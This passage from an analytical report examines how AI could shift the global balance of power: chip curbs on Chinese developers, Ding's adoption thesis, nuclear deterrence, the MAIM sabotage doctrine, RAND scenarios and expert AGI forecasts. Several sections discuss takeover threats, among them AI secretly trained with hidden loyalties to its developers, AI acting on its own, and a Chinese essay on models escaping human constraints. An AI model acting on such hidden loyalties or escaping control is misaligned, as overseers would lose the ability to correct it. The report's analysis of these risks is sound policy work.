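Chinese companies reported delays within days. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the rule could push it into 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Tencent has delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)).

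Moonshot's delay would increase its average lag by only three months if each new model were as close to the lead as before. A company's latest flagship model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year.

It is also too early to say that the chip rule caused these delays. Z.AI was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

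Chip controls probably limit the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model. A company can concentrate its chips on one training run, but it needs many more chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers. If wide use matters more than having the best model, the limit on how much AI China can run may be the more important effect.

### Jeffrey Ding's argument that adoption matters most

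Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries won past contests for industrial leadership by spreading new technologies most widely through their economies, wherever those technologies were invented. The usual account is that a country rises by inventing new products and dominating the industries that make them. Ding thinks the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. In his view, spreading them depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on a few brilliant scientists.

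He tests this on three cases:

- **Britain, about 1780 to 1840.** Britain is famous for its cotton mills, but Ding puts more weight on the spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists. Britain had more mechanics who could build machines, adapt them and keep them running.
- **The United States, about 1870 to 1914.** Germany dominated the new chemical industry, and much of the best science was European. American manufacturers made the most use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained many more mechanical engineers.
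- **Japan, about 1960 to 2000.** Japanese companies took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, and many people expected Japan's economy to overtake America's. It didn't. The United States put computers to work in more industries and trained more people to program them.

Three cases are too few to settle the question, and each has other explanations. The United States had a fast-growing population and a huge domestic market, while Japan suffered a financial crash in the 1990s. Britain invented many of the machines it adopted, so it is hard to separate the effects of invention and adoption. Japan is the most persuasive case because it went against what many experts expected at the time.

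If Ding is right, ranking 24th in AI use is a worse sign for America than a seven-month lag is for China. European firms said a lack of AI skills was their main obstacle to using AI more, which also fits his theory. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, though its robot installations suggest this is less true of factories.

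AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can supply the skills that adoption requires. A factory in 1900 needed engineers to redesign it before it could use electric motors well, but in 2035 the AI itself might do the redesign. Countries short of engineers would then catch up more easily, as long as they had access to the best AI. Suppliers can also withdraw AI more easily than earlier technologies. An American company can cut off a foreign customer immediately, whereas Britain had no way to switch off a loom already running in Massachusetts.

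The country that invents the technology would also gain an advantage if AI sped up its own development, because each generation of AI would be out of date before other countries had finished adopting it. Ding's theory therefore seems a good guide while AI needs people to fit it into their work, but a much weaker one for AI that can replace them.

### Two accounts of who falls behind

The Council of Economic Advisers and Leicht both warn of a widening gap between countries, but they differ on which countries are on each side of it. The council compares investment, performance and adoption, and finds the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put over $470 billion into American AI and about $50 billion into AI across the EU.

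By the council's figures, low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, while middle-income countries accounted for half. Poor countries often lack reliable electricity, internet access and data centres, and AI may work badly in their languages. The council notes that many of them skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and could do something similar with AI.

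The council doesn't say firmly whether a second Great Divergence is coming, and its figures, which leave out AGI, imply a fairly modest shift between the great powers. Its highest cited estimate for the United States is that AI would make output 45% larger over ten years. Even if no other country gained anything, that would raise the American share of world output from 14.6% to only 19.9%, a gain well short of eight percentage points.

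Some of its evidence is also weak. It notes that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries since late 2022. Countries at different stages of development grow at different rates anyway, so the gap is little evidence of AI's effect. The paper also partly argues for the administration's policies, which it lists at the end.

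Leicht assumes that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will take most of the gains, and asks what would happen to the 193 countries without a leading developer. These include Germany and Japan as well as Chad. In what he calls the permanent periphery, they might keep getting richer in absolute terms, but they would have less and less to offer the leading countries and little power to refuse their demands.

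He has restricted access in mind, and there were examples of it in 2026. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a small group that included no foreign companies or governments. The US government objected when Anthropic wanted to expand the group. By late May a few American firms had had the model for two months before everyone else. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic, the government used its export control powers, cutting off the rest of the world from Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic was describing the successor, Fable 5.2, as generally available, so the cut-off seems to have been temporary. It still fits poorly with the council's picture of America leading by exporting its technology.

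Two months is a short delay for most purposes. A German carmaker that gets a better design tool in July instead of May will hardly notice, because a new car takes years to develop. The delay matters more where one AI competes directly against another, as in cyberattacks or financial trading. Leicht argues that in such contests no model is good enough if the opponent has a better one.

His argument also depends on the gap getting wider. According to a Microsoft report from November 2025, models from seven countries ranked among the world's top 200, and the last of the seven, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. Such a short lag is hard to reconcile with a permanent periphery today. Leicht expects followers to struggle as the leaders' advantage in chips and money grows, and the November delays in China are early evidence for his view.

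He thinks middle powers, meaning rich or industrialised countries without leading AI, could make their position worse by protecting domestic AI companies. If a government makes its other firms use inferior AI, those firms become less competitive and need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan successfully protected young industries, but their economies were growing faster than those they were trying to catch up with. A country protecting its AI companies would be trying to catch up with an economy growing faster than its own.

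### What middle powers could bargain with

Leicht's main proposal is for countries to host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The companies are short of sites, electricity and local consent, which other countries could provide. Washington would find such a deal hard to break, because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. The November chip rule also encourages these deals, since it makes it easier to send chips to Malaysia or Brazil if an American company will own them. But the company would still control the model, and could stop serving the host country during a dispute over the data centre.

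Other countries control things that AI developers can't easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. China has a similar hold over critical minerals, which Nvidia depends on. Some countries host American military bases. Leicht also sees value in the industries that turn AI's designs into physical goods, such as German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing and Indian drug production.

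These positions are useful for bargaining, but using them would hurt the country that holds them. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, ASML would lose its customers, and the United States would have a stronger reason to develop its own machines. Leicht admits that none of these positions is permanent, but thinks they could give countries time and money to find the next one.

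Middle powers could instead build a leading model together. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, and more if they delay. That is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what American companies are spending on AI in 2026, so Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada could afford it between them. They would still need American chips, and at first probably American coding tools, so the US government could easily stop them. He thinks the project probably won't happen.

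## How an AI lead could become military and political power

Leading in AI would not by itself let a country control others. No country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for world domination. The United States probably came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. That monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin from blockading West Berlin or the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and little desire to fight another world war.

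An AI leader would face similar obstacles. It would have to turn better AI into new weapons, make them in large numbers, reorganise its forces to use them, and stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

### From better AI to usable weapons

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could supply weapons that let one country dominate its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome nuclear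 deterrence too and do as it liked with its rivals. The paper presents these weapons as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

AI would probably speed up design more than manufacturing. A country that designed a better drone would still need factories, materials and test ranges to produce a million of them. China installs far more industrial robots than the United States, so the country with the best designs might not be able to build the most weapons.

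Cyberweapons are an exception, because copying software costs almost nothing. But they often depend on flaws that the target can repair, and a rival a few months behind could use its own AI to find and fix some of them. A country that lost its power grid for a week would also still have its army.

Armed forces also have to learn to use new equipment. In May 1940, France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany. But Germany grouped its tanks in fast-moving divisions that coordinated by radio, and it defeated France in six weeks. AI might help an army reorganise, as it might help a factory, but generals would first have to trust it with decisions that could lose a war.

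### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle, because even a country that would lose a war can deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive to do terrible damage in return. Nuclear powers try to ensure this by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them around on trucks or protecting them in hardened silos. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time and intercept the rest, or stop the order to fire from getting through.

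The defender has the better odds. Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead missiles, and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one. The last column of the table assumes the attacker also has defences that stop 90% of the surviving missiles.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number surviving | Chance that none survive | Chance that none get through the defences |
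|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Even an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each missile and a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering a nuclear strike if the defender had 100 missiles, and about a one-in-three chance if it had 400. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which they would not be in reality. If AI located submarines by some new method, a flaw in the method could make it miss several at once, and the attacker could not fully test it without starting the war.

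The main argument that AI could make such an attack possible is that it could help find a rival's nuclear weapons. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might reveal the position of every nuclear submarine, creating a "transparent ocean", or locate every mobile launcher. It might also confuse a rival's leaders with elaborate deceptions or make missile defence work. A superintelligence might find another method that no strategist has thought of.

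There are good reasons to doubt this. AI can't recover a signal that the sensors never picked up, and water blocks most of the signals that satellites use. Defenders could also use AI to make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing. Even without advanced AI, they could build more missiles or prepare to launch as soon as they detect an attack, although the second option would increase the risk of war by mistake.

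The length of the lead matters most. China's lag of about seven months would give the United States far too little time to fill an ocean with sensors and build a reliable missile shield. China would also see much of the construction and could respond. The argument that an AI lead could become military power would be much stronger if a software intelligence explosion gave one country the equivalent of decades of research and its factories grew fast enough to build the resulting technology before others caught up.

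But nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its position in the world. The Soviet Union had more than 20,000 warheads when it broke apart in 1991. A country with subnuclear dominance could disable the power grids of a rival's allies, or win a regional war so quickly that other states changed sides. The rival would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over losses that did not threaten its existence. Deterrence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could let one country dominate the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could change the world order.

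### How the fear of losing could cause a conflict

Governments might act against a rival they expect to become dominant long before it does. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb, which shows that governments may consider preventive war and still decide against it.

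Beliefs about AGI could affect that decision as much as the technology itself. In 2025, RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

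The same belief encourages countries to race even if they think racing is dangerous. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, an agreement by both sides to hold back at 60, and losing either the race or control of AI at 0. If both countries race and neither loses control, each is equally likely to win. The table shows what the government can expect on average.

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
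|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 0 |
| Race, with a 20% risk of losing control | 80 | 40 |
| Race, with a 50% risk of losing control | 50 | 25 |

If the risk is 20%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the payoff of 60 from holding back together to the 40 they get when both race. If the risk is 50%, each does better by holding back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The threshold in this example is a risk of 40%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding dangers such as misuse and loss of control to models of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

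Governments would have to believe in the danger and be able to check what the other side was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Some researchers think a race could be less dangerous than this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. In a shorter race, governments would spend less time guessing who was ahead, but they would also have less time to correct a wrong guess.

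### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could discourage any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country racing for superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not start one. The possible attacks become more severe at each stage:

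1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centre.
5. The rival threatens other targets or starts a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, but that governments would have to maintain it. They want governments to agree on what each stage of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would make it less necessary to bomb data centres, and building the centres far from cities would reduce deaths if they were bombed. Countries would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited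 missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

They expect fortification to be impractical anyway. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The delay might deter a government, but the cost is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, since American companies now spend comparable sums on AI every year.

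*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies three weaknesses. The threats could lead to military conflict, sabotage would probably only delay AI, and deterrence could become unstable if companies learned to resist sabotage. If AI projects were safe from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival continue and bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

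It would also be hard to know when to attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and much of the progress consists of ideas and code that satellites can't see. A government that attacked too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial product, while one that waited for proof during a software intelligence explosion might get it months too late. Destroying a data centre would also leave copies of the model stored elsewhere and the researchers' knowledge of how to train it.

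These problems arise partly because AI is unlike a nuclear weapon. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, argue that comparing the two obscures differences in how they work and affect the world. They also argue that treating competition between the US and China as a new Cold War leaves out other countries. This second point applies to MAIM, because an AI project would need to worry about sabotage by any capable state and might not know which one was responsible.

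MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a plan for stability. Rivals would probably try to sabotage a project they thought would make them helpless, and that risk might persuade a government not to announce one. But American companies are investing in huge, visible data centres as if they do not expect China to disable them. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could be worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

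RAND has also published a less confrontational proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path development takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new military capabilities, without depending on winning the race or slowing it down. This would help against a temporary lead, but it would offer less protection if a lead could become permanent.

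### RAND's scenarios for the world after AGI

In an earlier RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed a wider range of dangers: sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. Only the first two require a country to turn a lead into power over others. The other three could weaken every government, including the leading country's.

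*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) turns these possibilities into eight scenarios, sorted by who benefits and by whether many organisations develop AGI or control of it is centralised.

| Outcome | Many developers | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads | The New '90s |
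| Its rivals gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, the United States is far ahead of everyone else, as it was after the Soviet collapse. Authoritarian Advantage puts China in that position. In Cold War 2, AGI is more widely available and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. The third row covers outcomes in which both the United States and its rivals lose power. Pavel and colleagues warn that nonstate groups could become much more powerful if AGI spread widely. In The Corked Bottle, countries stop developing AGI after a large AI malfunction.

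Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact and don't claim they are the most likely outcomes. They reviewed published work, drafted the scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews. They spoke mainly to AI experts, which they say may have led them to overlook factors outside the technology. They also assumed from the start that AGI was possible and would transform the world. The scenarios therefore help governments consider what could happen, but they aren't evidence that AI will upend the world order.

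They conclude that centralisation is crucial to the outcome. But they chose it as one of the two ways to sort the scenarios, so the exercise illustrates this view more than it tests it. The table also shows one weakness in the idea of a national lead, since in half of the scenarios AGI either weakens both the United States and its rivals or is never finished.

### Taking power from within

A small group could use AI to take over its own country. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. Such a group would need an advantage only over its domestic opponents, so it could succeed even if other countries had equally good AI, and foreign nuclear weapons would do little to stop it.

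Until now, people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Replacing soldiers with robots and AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that protection. AI could also replace the officials, police analysts and technicians who might otherwise warn the public or refuse to help.

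In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought described three ways AI could help a leader or small group seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could secretly train AI to serve them, and the army might later adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was unusually good at planning, hacking and persuasion. Governments could reduce these risks by training military AI to refuse illegal orders, inspecting it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

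The threat of a group using AI to seize power depends on how much of the state already runs on AI. If soldiers and officials still do most of the work, a group with a brilliant AI adviser would need to win them over, as past plotters did. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove once it was in power. A takeover in the leading country could change the world order immediately, because one group would control its army, alliances and AI, even if the country's share of world output stayed the same.

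A company could also become powerful enough to rival governments. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, but the British government took over its territory in 1858. AI companies don't have armies, and they depend on states for electricity, chips and legal protection. The US government showed its power over them in 2026 when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

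A government might find it harder to exert that control if its army and administration could not function without one company's AI. Owning part of the company would be one way to keep some influence. Senior US officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that his company could voluntarily give the government shares. Government stakes would reduce the risk of a company acting alone, but they could increase the risk of a president and a company acting together.

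### How governments treat the matter now

The US government describes AI as a contest that it has to win. The official website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* refers to a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence" and reported that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence". US officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term doesn't imply that they expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything.

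The administration has mostly relied on voluntary oversight. In June, Trump set up a voluntary system for evaluating leading models, and the Commerce Department has since reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The White House released an agreement with the industry alongside the September order, and Vice President JD Vance said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported.

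In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days to do its work, until about the start of February 2027. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, told Curi that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win". But Curi reports that Bessent has encouraged some oversight, while the Pentagon's Emil Michael and others worry that regulation would slow American companies down.

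China's public statements put more weight on shared danger. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. It also covered military risks, including command systems that leave people less time to decide and errors that quickly escalate a conflict. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

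*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But it also notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slower development. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for using export controls to divide the AI industry and for bypassing the United Nations, which he thinks makes cooperation on military AI harder. The essay is therefore evidence that these risks have become acceptable to discuss at a high level in China, but not that Beijing would give up a lead.

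The two governments have begun to discuss limits. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These steps could help prevent the kind of conflict MAIM might cause, because a failed training run can look like sabotage.

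Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's record of the meeting. Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment leaves both countries free to build AI as powerful as they can.

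## What expert panels and surveys predict

Experts have often forecast when advanced AI will arrive, but rarely what it would do to the balance of power between countries. The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and also helped run the economists' survey described earlier.

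### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions so the groups can be compared.

The institute calls each round of questions a wave, and not everyone answers every one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts in the second wave, in August and September 2025, were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than a third of the experts worked at think tanks and fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so LEAP's "median expert" is not a typical AI researcher.

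Panel members usually give a range as well as a central estimate, and they explain their reasons in writing. The institute reports the median, or middle answer, for each group. If the median expert gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030, half the experts chose 2030 or earlier and half chose 2030 or later. The median can hide wide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

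Outside data, such as the FBI's figures on cybercrime losses, settle many of the questions. Where no such data exist, the panel decides. For example, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has.

Using the panel as the judge led to a mistake in the first results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, much like those in the economists' survey, and asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario had come closest to reality. They answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

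The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid differs from the probability that progress will be rapid. One panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel agrees. Both would answer 23%, although only the second thinks rapid progress could happen. Readers explained the problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised both the post and its report. The 23% therefore can't be compared with the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress in the other survey.

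### How much the panel expects AI to matter by 2040

In April and May 2026, LEAP's eighth wave asked how AI would rank by 2040 among past technologies. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The table shows the average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The first row is the probability left over after the other rows.

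| Level by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below: technology of the decade, or less | credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts thus saw a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity within 14 years. They also saw about a one-in-three chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture, which took thousands of years to change how most people lived.

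The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

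The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

This scale measures how much a technology changes society as a whole, whichever countries gain from it, so a high rank doesn't imply a new world order. All the industrial powers adopted electricity, for example. If AI spread quickly enough, it could reach Level 8 or 9 and leave every country's share of world output roughly unchanged.

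### When the panel expects AGI

In the same wave, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong. To get an overall probability, we have to multiply the experts' figures by 0.8.

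| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability is only about 40% by 2050. If it rises steadily between the dates in the table, it passes 50% around 2057.

This is an approximation, because it multiplies one median by another. Suppose there are only three experts:

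- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. Her overall probability for 2050 is 19%.
- Ben gives it 80% and 50%, or 40% overall.
- Carla gives it 30% and 90%, or 27% overall.

The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the overall probabilities is 27%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the experts who were most confident that AGI would come also expected it soonest. That is probably true of most of them, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, though the exact figure can only be calculated from the individual answers.

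If AGI took ten years to change the balance of power, it would have to arrive by about 2045, not 2050, to do so by the mid-2050s. The same method puts the chance of AGI by 2045 at about 31%. Combined with that figure, a 70% chance for each of the three later steps would give the whole chain about an 11% chance, less than half the 24% in the earlier example. AI that falls short of AGI could also shift power, so the overall chance of an upheaval could be higher than 11%.

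The answer also depends on what counts as AGI, and the institute's post gives two definitions. In the main text, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. It is unclear which definition AI would meet first, because the footnote's performance standard is higher but doesn't require success in every occupation.

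AI's economic and military effects could begin to change the balance of power well before the date LEAP members are forecasting, which is when AI meets the definition in the main text. One occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay that date, even if AI already did most of the work in laboratories, banks and military planning. The panel might also take time to agree that AI had met the definition.

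### How wording can move the date by decades

In earlier surveys of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

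An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so a difference between the two groups of researchers probably doesn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that, before giving a date for all occupations, people had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated.

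Researchers also tended to give later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. Such inconsistency is a reason to doubt any survey that relies on a single wording. The forecasts also changed quickly. A year earlier, the 50% dates had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The 2023 dates aren't a good guide to what researchers think now, because the survey predates today's AI agents.

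Forecasting platforms have the same problem. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, one long-running question asks when a general AI will be able to pass as human in a long conversation with judges trying to expose it, pass exams in many subjects, write code and assemble a complicated model car. At the end of 2024, the median forecast was about 2031. That figure is now two years old, and Metaculus forecasts change with the news. An AI could pass all these tests and still be worse than good professionals in many occupations, which is one reason to expect Metaculus's date to be earlier than LEAP's.

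Many specialists in international affairs also expect AGI fairly soon. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists, conducted in November and December 2025. Of these, 58% expected AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task" by 2036. The table compares this result with the other forecasts.

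| Who answered, and when | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Metaculus, end of 2024 | Pass set tests, including building a model car | 50% chance by about 2031 |
| Respondents in Aylward and colleagues, 2025 | Match or exceed people's cognitive abilities at any task | 58% of respondents expect it by 2036 |
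| LEAP experts, 2026 | Outperform most professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 40% chance by 2050 |

The 58% is a share of people, not a probability. If 58 people out of 100 thought AGI by 2036 was slightly more likely than not, and the other 42 thought it almost impossible, the average probability would be only about 30%. Even so, the geostrategists seem to expect AGI sooner than LEAP's experts do, despite having a definition that was at least as demanding. The LEAP figures imply less than a 20% chance by 2036.

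### What the panel expected of AI research

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was meant to help assess whether AI would speed up its own development. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mostly cover conditions for that speed-up, such as coding ability and computing infrastructure, and don't include a forecast of how much faster research itself would go.

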